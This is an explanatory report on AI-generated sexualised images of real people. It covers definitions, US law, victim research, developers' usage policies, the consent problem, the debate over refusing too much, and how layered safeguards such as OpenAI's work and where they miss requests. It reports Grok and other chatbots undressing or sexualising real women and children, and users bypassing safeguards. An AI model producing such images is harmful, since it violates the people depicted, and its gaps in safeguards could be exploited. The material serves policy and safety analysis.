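# Sexualised AI images of real people: how image generators refuse, how refusals are tested, and what safety research could add

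## What are sexualised AI images of real people, and whom do they harm?

A sexualised AI image of a real person is a picture that a generative model has made or altered to show someone recognisable nude, undressed or in a sexual pose without their consent. Image generators work from a written request, an existing photograph or both, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok now include them. The companies that run these systems rely heavily on refusal to prevent this abuse, meaning that the system declines the request or withholds the finished picture. How well refusal works depends partly on which images it is meant to block, and definitions of those images differ.

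Researchers class these pictures as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning nude, sexual or sexualised pictures of an identifiable person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. AI-generated NCII is NCII that a generative model created or altered. *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI-Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery* (Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, 2026) counts any sexualised content of a specific individual that exists without that individual's consent, even if its maker never shows it to anyone. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) extends the term to threats to make or spread such a picture for financial gain. The paper avoids "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" suggests that the person took part willingly. "Revenge porn" has the same problem, and revenge is only one of the motives for making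 or sharing these pictures.

### Consent, identifiability and nudity

A nude picture of an adult looks the same whether or not she agreed to it, so the definitions depend on consent but are hard to apply from the image alone. Consent to one use also doesn't extend to other uses. In the podcast *Consent in the Age of AI* (DiResta, Klonick and colleagues, 2026), Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, described her work with people who sell sexual pictures of themselves. Some of them regarded the re-sharing or editing of their pictures as theft from a business, while others felt it was both theft and a sexual violation.

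The other half of the test is whether the person is identifiable. Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026), in *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, a study of people who make sexual content with AI, use identifiability to separate NCII from erotic pictures of invented adults. They also point out that there is no technical specification for checking whether a given picture meets this standard. Face recognition scores how closely one face resembles another, but Redmiles told DiResta and colleagues that there is almost no research on how well it recognises people in generated pictures. Redmiles added that it is unclear whose recognition should count: the person's own, a close friend's, or that of followers who know her only from the internet. A picture can also be identifiable without being realistic, as most people would recognise a cartoon of Albert Einstein.

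The research definition, by contrast, does not require full nudity, and Qiwei and colleagues give the removal of a hijab as an example. What counts as exposure depends on what the person has chosen to cover. In the January 2026 WIRED magazine article *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs*, Tenbarge reviewed 500 Grok images and found that in about 5% of them users had taken religious or cultural clothing off a woman or put it on her. One Muslim writer has sued the social network X over Grok images that removed her hijab, according to the Brazilian news report *Muçulmana processa X por montagens do Grok que removem hijab*, published by Estadão.

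Chatbots do not reliably treat removing a hijab from a picture as an intimate edit. Guardian journalists asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini to do this to a picture of an AI-generated woman, so no real person was involved. All three eventually removed the hijab, although Gemini at first declined, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026). The same systems refused some requests to remove a dress, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026).

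Changes to head coverings are a small part of a larger class of edits. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sorted the requests behind about 1,500 public conversations on X in which Grok had sexualised a real person. Of these requests, 60.4% involved making an outfit more revealing, 54.1% involved changing it for a sexualised one, and 42.2% involved removing clothes or adding nudity. About a fifth involved altering the person's pose or the camera angle. One request could fall into several categories. A rule that covered only nudity would miss many of these edits.

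US federal law draws a smaller circle. Under the U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) it is a crime to publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without consent. Congress kept the two tests that researchers use, and wrote into the Act that a person who agreed to the creation of a picture has not thereby agreed to its publication. It then added conditions:

- The picture must be an "intimate visual depiction". Congress borrowed that term from an older provision, the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, where it means uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, sexual fluids, or sexually explicit conduct.
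- A reasonable person must find the picture, as a whole, indistinguishable from an authentic one.
- The publication must cause harm or aim to cause it.
- The content must not be a matter of public concern, or something the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting.

The offence therefore doesn't cover an edit that puts a colleague in a bikini or removes a hijab, an explicit cartoon of a named woman, or a photorealistic nude that never leaves its maker's computer. Qiwei and colleagues' definition covers the bikini, the hijab and the unpublished nude, while Redmiles still asks people about the cartoon in surveys. A criminal statute has reasons to be narrow, since people must be able to know in advance what could send them to prison. But a developer who refused only what the Act covers would let through a good share of what Fontana and colleagues found. Not all researchers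 use the broad definition either. Mink and colleagues use the Act's wording for AI-generated NCII, so counts made under different definitions may not be comparable.

### How a model comes to depict a real person

The simplest way to make such an image is to name the person. A model trained on many captioned photographs of a celebrity can connect the name with the face, so a written request is enough. Redmiles said that a model trained on many pictures of one celebrity may also produce a close likeness of her by accident, when the request names nobody. This route hardly works for most people, because their pictures were rare in the training data.

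Editing a photograph removes that limit because the user supplies a picture of the person, who need not appear in the model's training data. A yearbook portrait or a social media post is enough. The model keeps the face and repaints other parts of the image. The best-known use is nudification, which alters a clothed photograph so that the person appears undressed.

A user can also fine-tune an existing model, that is, train it further, on a handful of photographs of one person. The model can then depict that person in scenes that were never photographed.

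Who can refuse a request depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its operator's servers, so the operator can check each request and each picture. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it on their own computer without an operator checking what they do. People who fine-tune a model on a private person's photographs mostly use open-weight models.

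These abilities developed over about eight years. In December 2017, users of the forum site Reddit made dozens of nude pictures of famous women with a face-swapping model, according to Ding and colleagues. Face-swapping lays one person's face over another's body in an existing picture, and Qiwei and colleagues treat it as the main method until about 2022. It took technical skill, and the results were often unconvincing. Undressing software existed by 2019, but one early program could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women.

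Diffusion models then replaced much of this. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the picture fits the request, so it can create a new body and scene instead of pasting a face onto old material. After the release of open-weight diffusion models, people fine-tuned them into tens of thousands of variants designed to generate NCII, most of them for depicting women.

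With a chatbot that edits photographs, the only skill needed to make a sexualised image of a real person is writing a sentence. Fontana and colleagues explain that Grok's presence on X removed other steps too. Someone who wanted such an image used to need a tool, a source photograph, a private place to generate the image and a separate place to post it. On X, the photograph is often already there, and Grok's reply is a public post.

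Dedicated websites had already made the process cheap. In *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification*, Gibson, Butler and colleagues (2025) examined twenty of them in August 2024. The websites charged $0.64 on average, while makers on a specialist forum charged an average of $87.50 for a custom video. The prices are not directly comparable because a video takes more work than a still picture. The websites also required no expertise, and some took barely 15 seconds. Nineteen of the twenty explicitly focused on undressing women, and none checked whether the person in the photograph had consented.

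People still use the older methods. Of the 28 creators of AI sexual content whom Mink and colleagues interviewed, three disclosed making NCII. Between them, they had used nudification services, face-swapping, fine-tuning and general-purpose models whose safeguards they had bypassed.

### Harm to the subject and harm to the viewer

Qiwei and colleagues call it viewer-centred harm when a false image or recording deceives its audience, whether to swing an election or to sell a fraudulent investment. In 2024, for example, someone used an imitation of President Biden to tell New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary, which mainly wronged those who believed it. Subject-centred harm falls on the person depicted, because someone has used her likeness in a way she did not agree to, even if nobody is fooled. One picture can cause both, for instance when a forgery misleads voters and also harms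 the politician in it.

The distinction matters because many technical defences against deepfakes answer only the viewer's question. Detectors, watermarks and records of a file's origin all help to establish whether a picture is synthetic. Qiwei and colleagues set that property against consent:

| | With consent | Without consent |
|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic** | A person's own artistic nudes, made with AI | AI-generated NCII |
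| **Authentic** | Consensual pornography | Traditional NCII, such as a leaked private photograph |

Even a perfect detector could only sort pictures by row, but whether anyone has been wronged depends on the column. Redmiles made the same point to DiResta and colleagues: "'Is this media fake?' is different than, 'Is this media of me?'"

Sites that host AI-generated NCII routinely label it as fake, which suggests that their visitors do not need to believe it is real. Labels can also do harm, because a woman whose real photograph has leaked may have some protection as long as people can doubt it, and a tool that certifies the picture as authentic removes that doubt.

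Whether viewers believe the picture is real still matters. An employer who mistakes a forged picture for a real one may hold it against the woman in it, and a credible label could prevent that. The label would not change the fact that colleagues have seen the picture. One woman told the BBC that she felt "dehumanised and reduced into a sexual stereotype" after Grok users publicly used the tool to remove her clothing digitally, according to Dawn's *Grok AI being used to 'digitally remove women's clothing'* (2026). On X, the request normally appears in the same thread as the picture, so readers can see where it came from.

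### Who the victims are and what they describe

Fontana and colleagues made the largest measurement of who is targeted. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they repeatedly sampled Grok's public replies on X and kept about 50,000 conversations in which it had produced an image. An open-weight model labelled the conversations and flagged 2,643 of them. Human annotators helped to correct its labels, and the final estimate was about 1,500.

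In 85.9% of these the target was a single person, and 80.9% of the people targeted appeared feminine. Content creators made up 25.1%, celebrities 23.9% and private individuals 22.7%, with adult performers and politicians among the rest. The sample covers one public platform, where people tend to talk about those who are well known. Private individuals probably account for a larger share on nudification sites, where users supply the photographs. About 1,400 more conversations were left out because their images were no longer retrievable. Some of those images may have been removed because they broke the rules, in which case the count is too low.

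The same imbalance between the sexes appears among politicians. Ding and colleagues report that a 2024 investigation by the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, found tens of thousands of AI-generated intimate images of 26 members of the US Congress on eleven websites. Twenty-five of the 26 members were women.

Much of the detailed evidence on how this abuse affects people predates current image generators. For *It's Torture for the Soul* (2020), McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 75 victims of image-based sexual abuse, which covers taking, making and sharing sexual images without consent, and threatening to share them. The interviews took place between November 2017 and July 2018, with 25 people each in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Of the participants, 89% were women and 68% were under 30. Most had answered advertisements or heard of the study through others,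 so the interviews can show what the harm is like but not how common it is.

Five themes recurred in the accounts. Many participants described a rupture that split their lives into before and after; one woman changed her hair colour and deliberately gained weight so that people would not recognise her. The harm was also constant, because an image can resurface at any time, and one participant spoke of "such a level of permanence which affects everything". A related theme was a continuing sense of threat. One woman took an overdose without knowing whether the person who had threatened to release her images would ever do so. The other two themes were isolation, as people withdrew from friends and the internet, and a loss of liberty.

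It is reasonable to infer that AI-generated pictures cause similar harm, but the evidence is indirect, because only a very small number of the 75 people interviewed had been victims of digitally altered images. McGlynn and colleagues found that the form of the abuse did not determine how severe the harm was, and fear of rediscovery, shame before one's family and withdrawal from public life do not obviously require the picture to be genuine. Interviews on this scale with people whom chatbot users had digitally undressed would be much better evidence.

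Public opinion is less divided than the definitions are. According to Fontana and colleagues' summary, Brigham and colleagues surveyed US participants in 2024 and found strong opposition to both creating and sharing AI-generated NCII. Opposition was strongest when the picture showed a sexual act. Answers also varied with the respondent's gender, the relationship between the creator and the person depicted, and views on sexual consent. Researchers often study such attitudes with vignettes, short scenarios in which respondents imagine, for example, that a stranger has made a sexual cartoon of them, and then rate how acceptable that would be. Vignettes can measure judgements about cases that no statute has settled, though people may react differently to an actual image of themselves.

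Mink and colleagues interviewed three creators of NCII, some of whom maintained that they had harmed nobody. Their motives were sexual gratification, boredom, status in an online community and payment. The sample is far too small to generalise from, and the interviewees came from communities whose rules forbid such images.

### Images of minors

When the person depicted is under 18, consent is irrelevant because a minor cannot give it. The image may also be child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which many legal systems treat as a separate and more serious matter, whether it was made with a camera or a model. US federal law on CSAM has limits. One of its tests is whether an ordinary viewer would think the picture shows an actual minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct, and the U.S. Code's definition of "indistinguishable" excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. Some intimate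 pictures of real children also used to fall outside the legal definition of CSAM. According to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact*, the 2025 Act closed that gap.

The Act's publication offences are simpler when the person depicted is a minor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, the consent and content conditions that apply to adults do not apply in the same way. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly published the picture and meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. The maximum prison sentence is three years, compared with two when the victim is an adult.

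The same tools are used to make sexualised images of both adults and children. Of the twenty websites that Gibson and colleagues examined, seven stated that the person in the photograph should be an adult, and all seven put this in their terms of service, where few users would look. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that children appeared in at least 23,000 of the roughly three million sexualised images that Grok, a general-purpose system, produced around the turn of 2026. When a photograph shows an adult, a system has to consider whether that person consented, which it cannot determine from the image. When it shows a child, the system only has to recognise the person's age, but it cannot reliably tell from a face whether someone is seventeen or nineteen.

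## Where do developers draw the line between an ordinary edit and a sexual one?

Companies that run image generators publish rules in usage policies, which set out what customers may not do, and in model specifications, which set out how the model should respond to requests. The major developers all prohibit NCII in some form, but they disagree about sexual pictures of invented adults and have written very little about swimwear.

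### The published rules

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. The October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025) covers how its models behave, and its *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) dates from July 2025. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has not changed since December 2024. xAI now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) took effect on 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers its Claude models, took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the *Anthropic API Usage Policy* entry on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company terms.

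| | Sexual content with invented adults | Sexual content with real people | Other changes to a real person's likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No general ban on users; models should avoid erotica outside artistic, scientific, news and similar contexts | Bans "non-consensual intimate content" | Requires explicit consent for any edit of a photograph |
| Google | Bans explicit content, with possible exceptions for education, documentary, science and art | Bans NCII | Bans uses of personal data that lack legally required consent |
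| SpaceXSI (xAI) | No general ban | Bans undressing people or placing them in an "intimate or sexual context" | Bans deceptive impersonation and defamatory portrayals |
| Anthropic | Bans sex acts, fetish content and erotic chat | Bans NCII and tools designed to produce it | Bans deceptive impersonation and privacy violations |

Google and Anthropic prohibit explicit sexual images even when they show no real person. Anthropic's list covers sexual acts and fantasies, so it doesn't clearly cover a plain nude study of an invented figure. Google's exception for art could allow such an image.

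xAI is the most permissive of the four about invented people. Elon Musk said Grok was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as an R-rated film would, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The company's privacy policy of October 2026 still warns that the service may contain "sexual situations", depending partly on the mode a user selects, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*.

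OpenAI has also relaxed its rules on sexual and violent content. It did so in February 2025, describing the change as a move away from "AI paternalism", and that October it announced a further loosening that would keep its limits on deepfakes, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Model Spec published later that month still steered models away from erotica, but OpenAI wrote in it that it was exploring ways to allow erotica in age-appropriate contexts while "drawing a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. The current usage policies contain no general ban, but ChatGPT may still refuse an adult's request, because a company can train its models to decline things its policies don't forbid.

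Developers' rules on real people differ mainly in how they treat consent. Google and Anthropic prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery, so in principle that rule doesn't cover a picture its subject agreed to, though their separate bans on explicit content may. xAI lists undressing real people among the ways to violate someone's privacy or right to publicity and makes no exception for consent. It is unclear whether this would stop a woman from undressing a photograph of herself. The current wording is broader than that of an earlier version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which prohibited depicting people "in a pornographic manner", a description that would rarely fit a bikini edit.

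Only OpenAI requires explicit consent for any edit of a real person's photograph, sexual or not. Taken literally, the rule would forbid someone to brighten a group photograph without asking everyone in it. A model that enforced this would refuse most photo editing, so in practice the rule mainly makes the user responsible. When a user names a public figure in a text prompt instead of uploading a photograph, OpenAI presumes that the person doesn't object. It explains on the same page that its image generator can often depict public figures this way, and that those who object can fill in a form to opt out.

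### Swimwear, underwear and poses

None of the four companies mentions swimwear or underwear in its list of banned sexual content. Google's example of explicit content is material created "for the purpose of pornography or sexual gratification". Because this test depends on purpose, the same picture of a woman in a bikini could pass or fail depending on who asked for it and why. xAI's "intimate or sexual context" could cover a bikini in a bedroom but not one on a beach. OpenAI's rule on edits bars a stranger from putting a woman in a bikini without her agreement, whether or not the bikini counts as sexual.

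In limited tests, WIRED found that basic requests in English could get mainstream chatbots to turn pictures of fully clothed women into bikini deepfakes, according to The Star's *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (2025). Google responded that it had clear policies against sexually explicit content, which leaves unclear whether it considered these pictures explicit. OpenAI told WIRED that it had loosened some guardrails that year around adult bodies in nonsexual situations. That may explain why the edits went through, since a model that has learned to treat a swimsuit as ordinary poolside clothing may make the swap regardless of whose body it is showing.

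In January 2026, the Guardian reported that Claude declined to put a woman into a bikini, while ChatGPT and Gemini did so but went no further. The written rules on this have hardly changed since. Google's policy predates the report. OpenAI's changelog for its latest revision lists new language on training other models, children and teenagers, high-stakes uses and national security, but nothing on swimwear. xAI changed the most. In January it announced that it had blocked the Grok account on X from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), and its August policy contains the wider wording on undressing. But that policy doesn't mention bikinis or any other garment, so readers have to infer how Grok should treat swimwear from the January post on X and a phrase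 about "context".

Outside critics of Grok have been less hesitant to class swimwear edits as sexual. *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse* (2026), an expert comment from the University of Oxford, lists underwear, bikinis, transparent clothing and sexualised poses together when describing Grok's sexualised edits. A rule that relies on clothing can miss sexualised poses, because a model can sexualise a photograph by changing the pose or camera angle without removing any clothes. Some of the users whom Fontana and colleagues studied asked Grok to make such changes. Of the four policies, xAI's most clearly covers them, since its wording includes any alteration that puts a real person in a sexual context.

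A developer also has to choose whether to judge the finished picture or the change. Suppose someone uploads a beach photograph of a friend in a bikini and asks for a litter bin to be removed from the background. The result shows a real woman in a bikini, but the edit hasn't exposed any more of her body. If the same person uploads a photograph of her in a winter coat and asks for a bikini, the result may look much the same, but the edit has undressed her. A filter applied only to the result would have to treat the two requests alike. In *Image Generation*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complained of this problem, writing that the system would refuse to remove a stranger from a holiday photograph because a girlfriend's shins were showing. This is a single complaint based on light testing. OpenAI has since described, in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a check that uses both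 the uploaded image and the request, which makes it possible to distinguish between the two kinds of edit.

### One request from three people

Comparing a photograph before and after an edit shows how much the edit exposes, but not whether the person in it agreed to the change. The same photograph of a woman in a summer dress, with the same request to replace the dress with a swimsuit, could come from different senders. The woman herself might send it because she is thinking of buying the swimsuit. A clothing shop that has her signed permission to use her likeness might send it to get catalogue pictures without paying for another shoot. A stranger might send it after copying the photograph from her social media account.

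A model that receives only the photograph and the request cannot tell the three senders apart. Its answers may vary because generation is partly random, but the variation will have nothing to do with consent. More training on photographs would not help, because the photograph does not show whether the woman agreed to the edit. The sender could add "this is me", but a stranger can type that as easily as she can.

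OpenAI's *Model Spec* takes two incompatible approaches to this problem, though neither passage is about photographs. The model should decline to write a political message tailored to change the user's own vote, because otherwise people could get round the rule by claiming to be whoever they hope to sway. But when a user supplies sensitive text to translate or rewrite, the model should assume that the user has the rights to it, since OpenAI's terms forbid violating other people's rights. OpenAI permits this because it sees little added risk in transforming text that the user already has. That reasoning does not apply to the swimsuit edit, because the stranger has only a picture of a woman in a dress and the edit would give him a new one. The exception for supplied text also excludes new disallowed material, so it would not permit undressing anyone.

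The developer is left with a few possible policies, and they produce these results:

| Policy | The woman pictured | The shop | The stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every swimwear edit of a real person | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Allow swimwear, refuse underwear and nudity | Gets the picture | Gets the picture | Gets the picture |
| Ask the sender to declare consent | Gets the picture | Gets the picture | Gets the picture by lying |
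| Check consent independently | Gets it after proving who she is | Gets it after a check of the release | Refused, unless he forges the proof |

**Refusing all such edits** is the simplest policy to apply, and the only one in the table that stops the stranger without anyone checking documents. It also blocks the woman and the shop, who have done nothing wrong. The system must still recognise that the photograph shows a real person, which is getting harder as generated faces improve.

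**Allowing a defined set** means deciding in advance which changes are acceptable from anyone. Google does this in Try-On, a tool that shows shoppers how clothes would look on the person in an uploaded photograph. It supports tops, bottoms and dresses but excludes lingerie and bathing suits, so none of the three senders would get the swimsuit, though all of them could get a different dress. Such a list is predictable, and shoppers can check it before uploading anything. But someone has to decide whether it includes a sports bra or a sheer top, and the stranger who copied the woman's photograph can still dress her in anything on the list. Allowing swimwear but not underwear would serve the shop better, but it would also let the stranger put her in a swimsuit. Automatic sorting also makes errors. Information Age's *Google says AI fashion try-on blocks kids, risque clothing* reported that Google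 conceded the tool would not always get it right, and that testers seemed able to upload pictures of other people despite the rule against it.

**Requiring proof of consent** means very different things at different companies. Try-On relies on a clause in its terms that makes the user "solely responsible" for having the permission of anyone pictured. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, users of the video generator Sora had to attest that people in uploaded photographs had consented. An attestation makes a careless user stop and think, and it gives the company grounds to close an account later, but a user without consent can simply lie. Luma AI, another developer of image and video generators, has a stricter rule for sexualised pictures of real people. Its *Content Policy* requires consent to be explicit, freely given and documented.

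Asking for documents would work for the shop, which already has a signed release on file. The operator would still have to confirm that the signature belongs to the woman in the photograph and that she agreed to this use. A model who posed in a dress for a catalogue may not have agreed to appear in a generated swimsuit. The check would be more intrusive for the woman editing her own picture. She might have to show an identity document or take a live photograph of her face, and the operator would hold a record linking her legal identity to pictures of her in swimwear. If that record leaked, it could cause the kind of harm the check was meant to prevent.

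OpenAI says the "characters" feature in Sora lets people choose who may use their likeness and withdraw permission later. It can only help people who have registered. Google has a form for reporting that another user altered your likeness with the Gemini app without your explicit consent. People can use it only after the picture has been made and they have discovered it, and the form does not serve as a request to take the picture down.

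### The argument over refusing too much

A developer who cannot tell whether the person pictured has consented may want to refuse any edit that comes close to being sexual. The objection is that this leads to over-refusal, in which a system turns down requests that its own rules allow, and that the people affected are hard to count because the images they wanted are never made.

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, described a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards a narrower focus on real-world harm in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, published when the company added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025. Broad restrictions always feel safest, she wrote, and staff at an AI company tend to picture the worst case vividly while overlooking many small benefits, such as a joke between friends. She also argued that a refusal can itself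 be insulting. An earlier model had declined to make a person in a picture heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian, which implied that those features were offensive.

Jang's reasoning also applies to pictures of bodies, though she did not discuss swimwear or nudity and favoured stronger protection wherever minors were involved. A system that treats all nudity as pornography will refuse a life-drawing reference or an illustration of how to examine a breast for lumps. OpenAI accepts this point for text in its *Model Spec*, which counts it as a mistake to refuse a biological question about intercourse on the grounds that it is erotic. Fashion is a large and ordinary use of pictures of people in little clothing. Adults also have an interest in pictures of their own bodies, including sexual ones. For those who sell such pictures, like the people Redmiles interviewed, a blanket refusal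 meant to protect consent takes away a working tool even though they have already consented.

The usual reply is that wrongly refusing a request is easier to undo than wrongly allowing one. Someone who is refused can rephrase the request, use ordinary editing software or take another photograph, but someone whose sexualised picture has gone online can't be sure of ever getting every copy removed. The speed of publication strengthens this reply. Grok could post its pictures publicly on X, so thousands of people might see one before the woman in it could object. The victims McGlynn and colleagues interviewed described the permanence of the images as a large part of the harm.

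The reply is a good one, but it doesn't settle how cautious a developer should be, because there may be many more wrong refusals than abusive pictures. The trade-off can be written down. Let *p* be the share of requests for a given edit that come from people without consent, *B* the benefit of one legitimate edit, and *H* the harm of one abusive edit. Allowing the edit does more good than harm only if

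(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*, which is the same as *p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If one abusive picture does 99 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good, the developer should refuse such requests when more than one in a hundred lacks consent. The longer an abusive picture can circulate, the more harm (*H*) it does, so the threshold is lower when a picture can't be withdrawn.

Both sides tend to argue as though they knew *p*. Only the operators have the logs, and even they can't tell from them whether the person pictured consented. *p* must also vary a great deal from one edit to another. Few people have a sinister reason to swap a coat for a raincoat, but a request to swap a stranger's coat for underwear is much harder to explain innocently. It can change over time too, because a service that becomes known for allowing an edit will attract people whom other services refused.

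*H* and *B* should count only what the refusal changes. If the stranger can get the same picture within a minute from a nudification website, refusing him prevents less harm than it seems to. Likewise, the shop loses little from a refusal if it can photograph the swimsuit next week. But the chatbot's refusal is still enough to stop some people, who would type a sentence beneath a photograph on X but would never go looking for a specialist service.

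Much of the case against over-refusal concerns images that don't depict real people. An artist who wants a nude study, or a clinic that wants a diagram, rarely needs an identifiable person's face. A developer can allow both and still refuse to undress anyone's photograph, which is close to what xAI has put in writing. Most of the remaining legitimate requests come from shops and from adults editing their own pictures. Unlike someone editing a stranger's photo, these users can prove consent, so it is reasonable to refuse swimwear edits of real people by default and make exceptions for customers who complete a consent check. The check is a modest burden for a shop that already has a release on file, but it may be more trouble than the picture is worth for a woman who only wants to see herself in a swimsuit. A developer who adopts this policy should acknowledge that it inconveniences her to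 protect other people.

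## At which points can an image generator stop a request?

The operator of a hosted model can enforce a rule against undressing real people at several points, from selecting training pictures to reviewing an account weeks after its user received an image. Together these checks form the safeguard stack.

OpenAI described one such stack on 8 September 2026 in its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, a published report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards. A card for version 2.6 has since appeared on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page. To see how the steps work, suppose a man uploads a photograph of a colleague in a summer dress and asks ChatGPT to show her in her underwear.

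### From the training data to the finished picture

The earliest safeguard is filtering the model's training data, which happens long before a user types anything. OpenAI runs candidate training material through classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, and uses the results to keep out or reduce harmful content, including sexual content involving minors. Qiwei and colleagues point out that the open datasets behind widely used diffusion models contained pictures of people's bodies taken without their consent, some of them CSAM. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) cites a Bloomberg News finding that a fifth of the captions for "Latina" in the training data of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, included explicit terms.

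A model trained on few explicit pictures should be worse at making them, though how much worse has to be tested. Filtering won't remove its ability to generate swimsuits and bare shoulders, which are common in ordinary photographs. It also won't keep the colleague's face out of the image, because the man supplies that himself. Filtering training data is therefore least likely to prevent bikini edits and changed poses.

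A language model checks the request against OpenAI's policy, and the image model receives it only if it passes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, described classifiers at this point instead. A classifier usually returns a score for each category of harm, and the developer chooses the score at which to refuse. For example, the free moderation model in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) takes in text and images and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category. A language model can compare the request with a written rule, which should help when someone describes a forbidden picture in unusual words.

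An image generator can also change a request instead of refusing or fulfilling it. Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before it draws, and OpenAI trained the model in that mode to turn rule-breaking requests into acceptable ones. The man might receive a picture of his colleague in a different dress.

A check on the words of a request works well when they reveal its purpose, as "underwear" does here, but badly when their meaning depends on the photograph. For example, "make it shorter" could refer to a fence or a skirt. The check can also miss a series of small edits that each look harmless.

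If the request passes, a "safety reasoning model" examines the text and pictures before they reach the image generator. This model is trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies and can block generation if any input breaks them. Checking uploads is useful against photographs that are already objectionable, above all CSAM. OpenAI detects known abuse images by hash matching, in which software reduces each picture to a string of data, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of pictures that reviewers have already identified. Hash matching can't identify new abuse images, so the company also runs uploads through a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection non-profit. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends the same combination to outside developers.

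None of this protects the colleague, whose photograph shows an adult in a summer dress. Most photographs that people want to nudify are harmless in themselves, so a check on the upload alone will let them through.

The system can recognise that an edit would undress a clothed woman only if it analyses the photograph and the request together. Unlike the April card, the Images 2.5 card lists a "combined analysis" of the two, meant to identify malicious edits. This analysis still can't establish consent, and it may also lead the system to refuse an edit to a realistic picture of someone who doesn't exist.

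If generation goes ahead, the safety reasoning model checks the finished picture before the man sees it. Generation is partly random, so an innocent request occasionally produces nudity, which earlier checks can't catch. The final check would have to compare the picture with the upload to tell whether a bikini was added or was already there, and it's unclear from the card whether it does. Under Qiwei and colleagues' broad definition, a picture blocked at this stage is arguably NCII already, even though no human has seen it.

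Finally, a company can act against an account, based on the user's history of requests. OpenAI monitors use both live and "offline", meaning after the fact. The Images 2.5 card gives details only for biological risks, where automated systems and human reviewers look for patterns of misuse and the company suspends some accounts. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a similar mix of automation and human review for misuse of its video generator generally, with penalties and a chance for the user to respond. A man who tries to undress ten different women in an evening is much easier to identify than one who makes a single attempt, even if most of his requests look ambiguous individually. Account monitoring is therefore weakest against someone who wants one picture of one colleague, and the company may act only after he has it.

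Some image generators have had far fewer safeguards. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* describes a single classifier for Stable Diffusion, built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. It is meant to identify "not safe for work" (NSFW) images, which usually means nudity and pornography. The checker examines the finished picture without access to the photograph or the request behind it, so it can't distinguish a nude of the colleague from a nude of an invented woman. OpenAI's stack at least has the information to try. The model card also lists many fields, including the developer, as "More information needed", so a company adopting the checker would have to find out for itself what it misses. The checker also protects people only where someone has an interest in keeping it switched on.

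### How the errors of several layers combine

The case for having several layers is that one may catch what another misses. Suppose that three checks each miss 10% of abusive requests. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one check makes a miss by the others no more likely, the share that passes all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If the three checks fail on exactly the same requests, 10% still get through, and two of the checks add nothing. Another check helps only if it catches requests that the others miss, so the number of checks alone doesn't show how much protection they give.

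The Images 2.0 card allows a rough estimate of how often the prompt check and the image check miss the same pictures. OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to break its rules, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them broke the rules. The prompt check caught 77.2% of those and the image check caught 87.3%. If the checks' errors were independent, both would have missed 22.8% × 12.7%, or about 2.9%, which is 20 pictures. Both actually missed 27, or 3.9%, so their failures overlapped only a little more than independent errors would. In thinking mode, both missed 58 pictures, close to the 56 expected if the errors were independent.

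These figures are encouraging, but they cover all of OpenAI's policy areas, including violence and hate, and may not apply to edits of real people's photographs. Some kinds of error are almost certain to recur at more than one check. The same safety reasoning model checks both the inputs and the finished picture, so if it learned in training to treat all swimwear as harmless, it will probably do so at both points. A gap in the written policy is worse, because if the policy doesn't mention sexualised poses, every layer that applies it faithfully will let them through.

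Companies can also share errors, because an image that a classifier misses at one company may well get past another company that uses the same classifier. According to Tech Policy Press, fewer than five commercial classifiers exist for finding new CSAM, and products from Thorn and Google make up the overwhelming majority of those that platforms disclose using.

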